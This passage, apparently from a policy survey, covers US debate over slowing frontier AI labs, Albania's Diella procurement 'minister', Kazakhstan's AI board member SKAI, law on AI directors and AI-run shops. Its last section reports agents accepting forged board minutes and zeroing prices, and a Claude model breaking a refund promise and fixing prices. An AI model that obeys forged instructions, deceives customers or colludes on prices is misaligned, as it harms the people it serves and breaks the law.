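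Congress has passed none of the proposals. In September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. A strong law would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and probably 67 there and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks 60 votes are possible because the midterm elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and several Republicans want action on AI. He thinks 67 would be very hard to reach unless concern about AI rises or Congress weakens the proposed rules.

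### Who would gain from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the charge. Sacks argues that assessments and audits are fixed costs that a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb, but the makers of many small custom models cannot. In August he had attacked an earlier proposal for a body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", a reference to American motor vehicle offices, which are known for their queues. He said China would win while models waited to be tested. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) gives a sympathetic account of his views.

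The point about small models does not fit the plan well, because Amodei would exempt everyone outside the frontier companies. The Frontier Act would also scale its audits to a company's revenue and resources. Safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models are dangerous too, since anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. They may be right, but a law that followed their advice would impose on small firms the costs Sacks complains about.

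Regulatory capture at the frontier is a more serious worry. A company trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI would have to meet the full requirements just as it became a real competitor. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to keep regulators in line, and Amodei's plan depends heavily on them. He suggests that CAISI could set the thresholds, but it has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so it might well rely on the companies for expertise.

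Trump made the opposite objection in September, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would, if strongly implemented, drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that bankrupted the largest laboratories would not entrench them, so Sacks and Trump can't both be right about the same set of rules.

Fist and colleagues support some preparation but worry about bad regulation. They want to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. If automated research passed a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

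### Rivals who do not wait

Sacks made the simpler point in September that a company that wants to slow down needs no permission from Washington, and Bolt (2026) endorses it in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Two examples give this some support. Altman said that the July incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and Anthropic has delayed a model without any law requiring it.

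But voluntary delays are likely to stay short while rivals keep going. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. A law could change this by slowing every American company at once. The companies also need the government's help because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei has asked for limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

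An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, and Amodei puts the American lead over them at six to twelve months at most, with rare exceptions. If each 90-day wait shortened the lead by 45 days, as in the example above, four generations of models would use up a six-month lead. He proposes to lengthen the lead with export controls while seeking an agreement with China. His plan therefore depends on the chip rule more than the rule's purpose would suggest. That dependence makes the plan fragile, because the government could grant the licences freely, or Chinese companies could make better chips of their own.

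Other critics think the plan barely slows anyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and reads the plan as an offer to slow to 85. He supposes that runaway self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. The longer wait is therefore a much more substantial proposal than Anthropic's experiment, even if the actual delay would be smaller than the total.

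Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently rather than approach it more slowly, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. His argument depends most on the last claim, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he believes it. Mowshowitz also wants to know whether Amodei would support a pause that included China, since that would remove an objection based only on rivals.

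### Checking that anyone has waited

Outsiders have trouble checking whether a company has waited as long as it promised. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that nobody outside will see the day it starts. Anthropic did disclose a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day wait is harder to check because it exempts safety work, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capability. An experiment on how to monitor agents, for example, might serve both.

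Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluators, whom he calls the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the records of what the new model did during the wait. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised such access, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also expects that a company could game its risk assessments if it chose to. A legal right of access would make it harder for a company to withhold relevant records from evaluators, though the law would still have to protect trade secrets.

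Compliance is harder to check between countries, because China is unlikely to admit American evaluators to its laboratories and the United States is unlikely to admit Chinese ones. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend faster work on verification technology that would allow agreements between governments that distrust each other. Limits on hardware look like the easier place to start. Chips occupy buildings and draw electricity, so inspectors could count them without reading anyone's research. To enforce a ban on using a model for a particular kind of research, they would have to know what the model was doing. The limit on chips would have to be revised as software improved, since the same chips would support more agents every year.

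## Albania's AI "minister" for public procurement

In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama of Albania presented an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work. In November 2026 his government was only beginning to build the software for that job, whereas the proposals for AI laboratories would slow the handover of work to agents that can already do it.

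Public bodies buy mostly through tenders, in which companies submit competing bids, and an official who can steer a contract towards one bidder can take a bribe for doing so. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission has repeatedly raised corruption in Albanian tenders in its annual reports on the country. In March 2026 Rama conceded that procurement still fell short of EU standards and set 2027 as the target for modernising it with AI, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026).

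### From chatbot to cabinet

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian for "sun", started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the portal where citizens apply for official documents. AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, built it and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC Color. By September 2025 it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to a government description reproduced in Javanews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The portal's older software still produced the documents, so the seal did not mean the assistant had decided anything.

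Two presidential decrees established Diella's role, though it is unclear whether it is a ministerial post. The first, on 12 September 2025, appointed Rama as prime minister and made him responsible for the creation and functioning of a virtual minister of AI named Diella. The second, three days later, appointed the cabinet and repeated the clause. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether this violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. The government's website, however, presented Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

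Rama promised that AI would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free", according to Dawn. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* reports that he also insisted he was delegating only the fast processing of data, not final decisions. The software would award contracts under the first arrangement but only advise the officials who award them under the second.

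On 18 September Rama gave up his speaking time in parliament to play a recorded speech by the avatar, a woman in traditional costume. He said the decree had made him responsible for Diella, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament while the opposition boycotted the vote, according to Fortune (2025).

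Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the avatar uses, learned of the change of role from the television news. In April 2026 she sued the government, arguing that she had agreed to play an AI assistant, not a minister.

In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants for members of parliament, according to Ukrainian News' *In Albania, "virtual minister" Diella will "give birth" to 83 AI assistants*. They would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they missed, suggest replies during debates and help with EU law. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The number matches the 83 seats Rama's Socialists won in 2025. The assistants would have no vote or other formal authority. But members of parliament are supposed to scrutinise the government, and those who relied on the assistants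 would get summaries and arguments from a system the government had supplied.

### The title and the work

A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was still in development and that its managers had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, ABC Color reported in September 2026. Yet Rama had already announced in May that local experts had written 450 pages of specifications, that the World Bank had approved them and that building could begin, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. Neither account describes a tender in which Diella took part.

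The planned system is more modest than the announcement. According to DESIblitz, the software would help officials at four stages of a tender, and a human expert would sign off on its recommendations at each one. The stages are drafting the terms of reference (the description of what the state wants to buy), setting the conditions for bidders, fixing a maximum price and checking bidders' documents. In Baum and Laux's terms, the expert would be a gate at every stage. Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, says that "everything is technically logged and monitored".

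In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement, in which a specialised purchasing body runs tenders for state institutions and AI helps analyse risks and prepare paperwork. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella, according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. A video message from Diella's avatar listed more than three million interactions and help with over 160,000 sealed documents so far, all on e-Albania, and described procurement as future work. The text of the message is in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

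The same month, Rama still described a procurement process run entirely by AI as his dream, though he said it was complicated, according to 24 Orë's *95% e shërbimeve online, synojmë një proces prokurimi tërësisht përmes inteligjencës artificiale*. In May he had cited a rise in the number of winning companies relative to the number of tenders as evidence that access to contracts had improved. The rise may be real, but the AI system cannot have caused it because nobody had built it yet.

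### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime (SPAK) put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. SPAK accuses both of violating equal treatment in tenders and of belonging to a structured criminal group, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Prosecutors suspect them of favouring certain companies by setting unlawful criteria. Other defendants allegedly intimidated rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals. SPAK has seized assets worth about €40 million from Karçanaj and four others.

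These are accusations, and the case was still open in November 2026, when Karçanaj, by then the agency's former director, was reporting to the prosecutors as they required. ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself to commit irregularities. No tenders were passing through it, so there would have been little opportunity. When The New York Times asked Rama about the case in January, he said "we have to wait and see", according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*.

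Even if the courts acquit everyone, the case matters to the project because it draws attention to AKSHI's control of the state's digital infrastructure. Whoever runs the agency would also run the software that is supposed to make corruption impossible. Von Rechenberg's *Korruptionsbekämpfung per KI?* quotes Denisa Kele, who teaches computing at the University of New York in Tirana, as warning that Diella could become a well-disguised instrument of abuse if the people who programmed it are themselves under suspicion.

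### Why the court left the decrees in force

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the clauses on Diella. They argued that the president had no basis in the constitution or the law for creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister responsibilities. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 by a majority and published its reasons on 9 November. It considered three possible grounds for reviewing the clauses and found that none applied.

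One was the court's power to review legal norms in the abstract. The majority held that the clauses are not norms, because they address one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule. They also do not create new powers or state structures by themselves. Radio Nacional (2026) explains that this put them outside the article of the constitution that the case depended on.

The complaint that the president had overstepped might have counted as a dispute between constitutional bodies over their powers. But the court held that a group of members can bring such a dispute only if someone has infringed one of the group's own powers, and the 39 had not identified one.

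The remaining ground was the court's power to review whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. The court found that the decrees did not appoint Diella to the cabinet or to any other constitutional body. It reasoned that the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to Diella because it is a platform without legal personality, has no rights of its own and cannot act independently. The court also held that Diella is not a ministry, since it has no organisational structure, assets or legal responsibility of its own, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

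The court never ruled on the merits because none of the grounds applied. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the decision did not confirm the post as constitutional. The outcome is odd but consistent, since the opposition's case depended on the decrees having created a minister, and the government kept its decrees because the court found that they had not.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also argued that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the cabinet and the administration work, so it was more than a matter of image. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* summarises their opinion. They had a point about the public, because a citizen who hears that a minister has checked a tender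 will probably assume that someone is answerable for the check, whatever the court has decided about legal personality.

A third judge agreed with the result but thought the first ground was enough. This judge warned that ruling on questions the opposition had not raised might prevent someone from raising them properly later, since courts do not normally decide the same matter twice.

### The limits the court stated

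The majority also set out how public bodies may use AI. Public powers come from the constitution and the law, and belong to the bodies and officials that hold them. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace such a power. Officials can give software a task, but they keep the authority and cannot avoid responsibility for what they do with its help by blaming the technology.

The court required a clear and predictable legal framework for AI, especially where its results could affect people's rights. Institutions must guarantee human oversight, cybersecurity, data protection and safeguards against biased results. They must also be able to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated or compromised its data.

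That last requirement seems well chosen for Albania, where prosecutors are investigating the system's former managers. But the court based its decision on other grounds, so it is uncertain how strictly it would enforce these limits in a later case. Much of the framework the court asked for was also missing. The Albanian human rights organisation KShH and science policy organisation SCiDEV (2025) found that public use of AI was growing fast without complete legal, ethical and institutional rules.

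Rama's dream of procurement run entirely by AI would have to fit within these limits. If software ranked the bids and an official signed the award without reading it, the official would bear the responsibility, as the court demands, but it would be harder to call this human oversight. As the software company that doubled its output shows, approvals without comment can increase quickly when work arrives faster than people can review it.

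### Nobody to bribe, nobody to arrest

Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody and fully fair dealings are hard. He argues that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and does not fear reprisals. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes the claim that Diella "never sleeps, she doesn't need to be paid, she has no personal interests".

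His best evidence is e-Albania. A few years ago, he says, people queued for a birth certificate and paid a bribe, and now they get it free with a click. This is plausible, because an official who can delay a document can charge for speed, and a portal removes the delay. But issuing a birth certificate requires no judgement, since everyone entitled to one gets the same thing, whereas in a tender somebody has to decide what makes one bid better than another. The portal's success is therefore stronger evidence that software can help with the routine parts of procurement, such as checking tax certificates, than that it can help with the rest.

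The Democratic Party asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or facilitated a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. According to the decrees and the court, Rama answers for the creation and functioning of the virtual minister, and the official who holds the legal power answers for each contract. But the government has never named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to ABC Color. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, thinks there should be a named person. Without one, officials might blame the software, much as in a joke the Lowy Institute repeats ("When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot"), and the software's makers might blame the officials.

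Human ministers in Albania are only partly accountable, although the opposition's question assumes that the police can arrest them. In November 2026 SPAK sent Belinda Balluku, Rama's former deputy prime minister, to trial with 27 other defendants over contracts worth about €400 million. She is presumed innocent. Eight months earlier parliament had refused, by 82 votes to 47, to let prosecutors arrest her, according to Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial*. Even so, prosecutors could investigate Balluku, Rama could dismiss her, and a court can now convict or acquit her, none of which could happen to Diella.

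Unlike the opposition, Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, thinks it is too early to judge Diella. He thinks the test should be whether it detects irregularities among bidders. He also points out that SPAK, founded in 2019, leads the fight against high-level corruption. SPAK's record so far is considerably better than Diella's, and it relies on people with investigative powers.

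### Where the discretion goes

Suppose a municipality invites bids to resurface a road, and three companies bid €820,000, €900,000 and €940,000. The tender requires bidders to have finished two roads above 1,000 metres in the past five years, and only the most expensive company has done so. Software that checks the documents perfectly will reject the other two, so whoever wrote the requirement has chosen the winner without having to tamper with the software. The municipality will pay €120,000 more than the lowest bid.

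Prosecutors allege that the corruption worked roughly this way, with Balluku's network tailoring tender requirements to selected companies and AKSHI's managers favouring companies through unlawful criteria. An incorruptible clerk at the end of the process would have stopped neither practice. Diella's value therefore depends heavily on the stage at which it is used. The table shows how an official could favour a company at each of the four stages of the intended design, and what software could do about it.

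| Stage | How an official could favour a company | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | Describe the purchase so that only one product fits | Compare it with similar purchases and flag unusual details |
| Conditions for bidders | Demand experience that only one company has | Estimate how many companies would qualify |
| Maximum price | Set it high enough for the company to overcharge | Compare it with past prices, which may themselves be inflated |
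| Document checks | Overlook a missing certificate | Apply the same check to every bidder |

Software is most reliable at the last stage, where officials already have the least discretion. At the earlier stages, somebody has to decide what counts as an unusual detail, how few qualified companies are too few, and which past tenders are a fair comparison. Many officials now make such choices, one purchase at a time, but in a central system the people who write its specifications, templates and instructions would make many of them for all tenders at once. A dishonest change to a template could then bias hundreds of tenders without any official in a ministry knowing. Jorida Tabaku, a Democratic Party member of parliament, fears a black box "that centralises power instead of bringing abuses to light".

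Centralisation also helps oversight, because one set of rules is easier to inspect than thousands of separate decisions. An official who wanted to tailor a requirement would have to override a recorded recommendation, which would leave evidence for prosecutors. These benefits depend on somebody outside the agency being able to see the rules and the records. When Diella was appointed, the government had not published how the software would work, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. Tomi Kallashi, an IT expert in Tirana, still complains that nobody knows what data the system was or will be trained on. He wants public datasets and a record of decisions that nobody can alter.

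Rama has moved partway towards his critics' position. In November 2026 he said that, contrary to what was said at the beginning, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and that anyone with concerns could follow it and check it by hand. That would help the losing bidder whose certificate the software misread. To help the two cheaper companies in the road example, these checks would also have to cover who proposed the requirement, when, and whether the template had changed shortly before.

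Other parts of the reform move power in the same direction, with or without AI. Rama says that ministries and ministers no longer have any role in tenders, because the central purchasing body and other agencies now run them. He also plans a virtual file on each business, managed through Diella, so that companies need not gather their documents for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. This would save small companies effort, but one wrong or malicious entry could shut a company out of every tender at once, whereas a lost document now shuts it out of only one.

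Diella also depends on foreign suppliers, and the EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) lists technological dependency and cybersecurity among the concerns about Albania's use of AI. Rama can withdraw the title at any time, but the system will be harder to withdraw once tenders run on it. Even the suspension that the court wants to be possible would stop the state from buying anything unless officials could still run tenders by hand. The government could preserve that ability by having the central purchasing body run some tenders without the software every year, and it could compare the results with Diella's.

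## A seat on the board: AI in company leadership

Albania's Constitutional Court left the decrees on Diella in force because they had not appointed the software to any office. Kazakhstan's government, by contrast, elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of directors of Samruk-Kazyna on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna is the state holding company for the railway and for major companies in oil, mining, energy and telecoms. According to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026), it has $96 billion in assets. Its board supervises the managers and votes on the largest decisions, such as the budget or the sale of a subsidiary.

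### SKAI's vote

Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on the fund's internal documents and its board decisions since 2008. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's head of digitalisation, explained in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) that each meeting has three to seven items, and that SKAI gives an opinion on each and votes accordingly.

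The board decides by simple majority, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. It had eight members in May 2026, including SKAI, so SKAI's vote could change a result only if the seven humans split four to three. Nothing suggests that this has happened. Ospanov said in January 2026 that SKAI had voted "for" on practically every item, as the other members had. These votes are weak evidence of SKAI's judgement, because SKAI consults 17 years of mostly approved proposals and may have learned to approve them, or management may bring only safe proposals to the board.

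SKAI attended six of the seven meetings held after its election in 2025. It does not sit on the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee, which examine matters in detail before the board votes. Its absence from them is strange, because its main advantage is that it can read all the material.

The word "independent" doesn't fit SKAI either. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of the fund's 2025 sustainability report, counts four independent directors, and SKAI is not one of them. A ministry owns SKAI's language model, a company in the fund's portfolio runs the computer it uses, and the prime minister chairs the board.

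Removing SKAI would be easy. The government is the fund's only shareholder and can end any director's term early. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, from the state railway's draft listing document for the Hong Kong stock exchange, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis". The government could end the pilot with one resolution, and SKAI's operators could switch it off sooner.

### The regulator's objection

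In January 2026 Kazakhstan's financial regulator told an association of minority shareholders that only a natural person (a human being) can be a director. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports that the regulator based this on article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies, which it said applies regardless of who owns the company. The regulator added that the fund's governance code has no rules on AI, and that an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility. The association also asked the Prosecutor General for an opinion.

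The government left SKAI in its seat. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice, still showed eight directors in May, and Samruk-Kazyna still listed SKAI on its website in August. If the regulator is right, SKAI's vote has no legal effect, and someone could challenge any resolution that passed only because of it. Resolutions that the human directors passed by a clear margin would still stand.

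On 12 November 2026 the anti-corruption service detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive, who had called SKAI's appointment a "quantum leap". Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026) describes him as one of several corruption suspects and does not connect the case with SKAI. When President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev introduced Zhakupov's successor on 1 December, he criticised ineffective boards and ordered a reform plan within a month. He also said that 57% of the fund's non-competitive purchasing was between its own companies, under rules the fund writes and enforces itself.

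The fund had presented SKAI as a way to make its governance more transparent. But a director, human or AI, sees mainly what management puts before the board. After SKAI's appointment, managers still had agenda control, the power to choose which options decision-makers see.

### VITAL, an adviser with a veto

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, said it had acknowledged a program called VITAL as an equal member of its board, according to Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014). VITAL analysed data on life-science companies and would vote on whether to invest in them. The firm's Charles Groome told Business Insider that the aim was "to draw attention" to developing VITAL as an independent decision maker (*A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*).

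According to Klee's *This algorithm now sits on a venture capital firm's board of directors*, most technology writers and experts thought VITAL's appointment was a publicity stunt. The newsletter Things That Caught My Attention pointed out that choosing investments is very different from being a director in law. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later said that VITAL had only observer status, but that the board had agreed not to invest without its support.

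If the partners kept to that agreement, VITAL could block any investment, although it had no legal vote. SKAI has a formal vote, but there is no known case in which it changed a result. Kaminskiy claims in Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom* that VITAL saved the fund from bankruptcy by keeping it out of "overhyped projects". He may be right, but to check this an outsider would need to know which projects VITAL rejected and how they fared.

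### Why directors have to be human

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person (section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law). The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires only one natural person on each board, so another company can fill a second seat. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban companies from serving as directors in most cases, but governments did not bring the ban into force for at least a decade. An AI system cannot be a director even under the looser British rule, because it is not a legal person of any kind.

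These rules support the duties that directors owe. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own. If a Delaware director breaks the duty of loyalty, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, and the director may have to pay out of her own pocket. A British court can disqualify an unfit director for between two and 15 years.

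Neither sanction works on software. SKAI has no money or career to lose, and if a court banned it from boards, another company could install the same model under a different name. The sanctions could only affect the people behind it. British law partly covers them through the "shadow director", a person whose instructions the board usually follows. A company that controlled a board's AI system might qualify, though the law exempts people who only give professional advice.

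### Companies with no human members

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described a way for software to control a company without becoming a director. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules.

1. Someone forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
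3. She leaves, and the agreement provides that the company carries on without members.

The program would then control an entity that can own property, sign contracts and sue. Nobody could revoke the program's authority, because the person who delegated it would be gone.

Whether this works depends on the state. The uniform act that many states have copied dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. Matthew Scherer, another lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that the statutes do not support that reading. Scherer seems more likely to win in court, since Bayern's reading would require judges to believe that legislators had created companies answerable to nobody without mentioning it. In practice, the US tax authority also requires an individual's name before it gives a company a tax number,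 and banks ask who controls an account.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument and expected serious consequences. He argued that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, that a company can move to a more lenient jurisdiction, and that states competing for registration fees have little reason to be strict. He expected companies controlled by algorithms to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. The danger would remain even if Bayern misread the statutes, because a program could pay someone to be the member on paper and follow its instructions. The registry would then list what looked like an ordinary small company.

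### Boards that adopt the AI's recommendation

The simplest way around the natural-person rule is to keep human directors who approve whatever the AI recommends. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees or from experts chosen with reasonable care. It is unclear whether this protection covers software, because the statute refers to experts as persons. A board could, however, ask a human officer to present the AI's analysis.

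The law limits how far directors can defer to an AI. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, with no written analysis of the price. A board that adopted an AI's recommendation without asking how the system had reached it would run a similar risk. But a board that asked a few questions and recorded the answers would probably avoid liability, even if it never disagreed with the system.

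This arrangement works, and it leaves people whom shareholders can sue. But it does not ensure that those people decide anything. The software company's reviewers, for example, approved changes without comment. Samruk-Kazyna is moving in this direction, with less publicity than SKAI received. Its *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* says that the fund already runs more than 35 agents in areas such as procurement, finance and legal support. The fund plans to extend them to the companies it owns, and it wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years. That support could range from translating a document to preparing a finished decision for signature.

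### State bans in the US

Several American states have moved to deny AI legal status, and some bills would also ban it from company leadership. The best known, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or in a similar role, and would void any such appointment. It would also bar AI systems from owning property and make the owner or user responsible for harm the AI causes. A 2025 Missouri bill had already proposed the same ban on AI officers, and the Missouri House of Representatives summarises a 2026 version.

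| State | What the measure does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Denies AI legal personhood | Enacted in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee (SB 837) | Excludes AI from legal personhood | Passed in April 2026, reportedly signed |
| Oklahoma (HB 3546) | Denies AI legal personhood | Passed the House 94–2, then a Senate committee in April 2026 |
| Missouri (HB 1769) | Denies personhood and bars AI officers, directors and managers | Missouri still on a list of pending bills in June 2026 |
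| Ohio (HB 469) | Denies personhood and bars AI officers, directors and managers | In a House committee in November 2026 |

AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed SB 837, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June. In Ohio, Representative Thad Claggett introduced HB 469 and chairs the committee considering it. He said in November that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators have until mid-December to pass them.

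SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's measure, calls AI a man-made tool that should have no more rights than a hammer. The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues. But a legislature can repeal a statute, and a ban on AI managers makes sense, whether or not AI is conscious, as long as courts cannot hold an AI to a manager's duties.

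The bans would change little for corporate directors, who generally have to be individuals already. They would matter more for officers and for the managers of LLCs, because the existing rules for them are looser. Ohio's wording seems broad enough to cover Bayern's design. But American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so someone who wanted an AI manager could form the company elsewhere, as LoPucki predicted. The Ohio bill also would not stop human directors from approving everything an AI suggests.

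### The case for AI in leadership

The best-known legal argument about AI in company leadership is *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020) by John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller. They expect AI to lower agency costs, which are what owners lose when managers pursue their own interests and what they spend on monitoring those managers. A human chief executive may buy a rival firm because running a bigger company pays better, but software has no salary. It can also read every company document and judge proposals by the same standard at any hour.

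Armour and Eidenmüller expect AI to fully replace human directors first in "self-driving subsidiaries", companies with a very limited function inside a larger group. This is a sensible place to start because the software's task is narrow and the parent company can take back control. They also expect directors at the top of the group to face more oversight work and legal risk as the group relies on AI.

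But as with Albania's procurement software, the people who set the AI's goal, choose its data or write its instructions can still favour themselves, and that work alone does not give them a director's duties. A subsidiary can also fail with debts it cannot pay, which the parent company normally does not have to cover. The Ohio bill would let creditors pursue a parent that had deliberately left an AI-related subsidiary short of capital. Compulsory insurance would protect creditors more reliably, since they would not have to prove intent.

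### AI systems that ran real shops

The store trial that Wheeler and colleagues cite was Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with the company Andon Labs. In spring 2025, a Claude model managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and turned $1,000 into less than $800. The model did not take a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15.

For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and made another agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and weeks that ended in a loss became rare. But Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed the improvement less to Seymour Cash than to better tools and fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer.

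The Wall Street Journal tried a similar system in its newsroom in late 2025, and within weeks the shop was more than $1,000 in the red. Reporters sent the agents forged board minutes that suspended the chief executive's authority to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. The agents accepted the forgery and set every price to zero. A human manager might have called a director to check, but the agents had no reliable way to tell a real withdrawal of authority from a fake one. Signed grants, like those in the proposals for delegation between agents, would have given them one.

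Models have since become much better at business, but in one test this led to misconduct. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year of running a vending machine, under instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The model promised a customer a refund and did not pay it, and in a version with competitors it arranged to fix prices. All the money went to the business, so this was excellent management by the standard of agency costs, but a human manager who fixed prices in the United States could go to prison.

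## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whether the maker or the buyer sets the role

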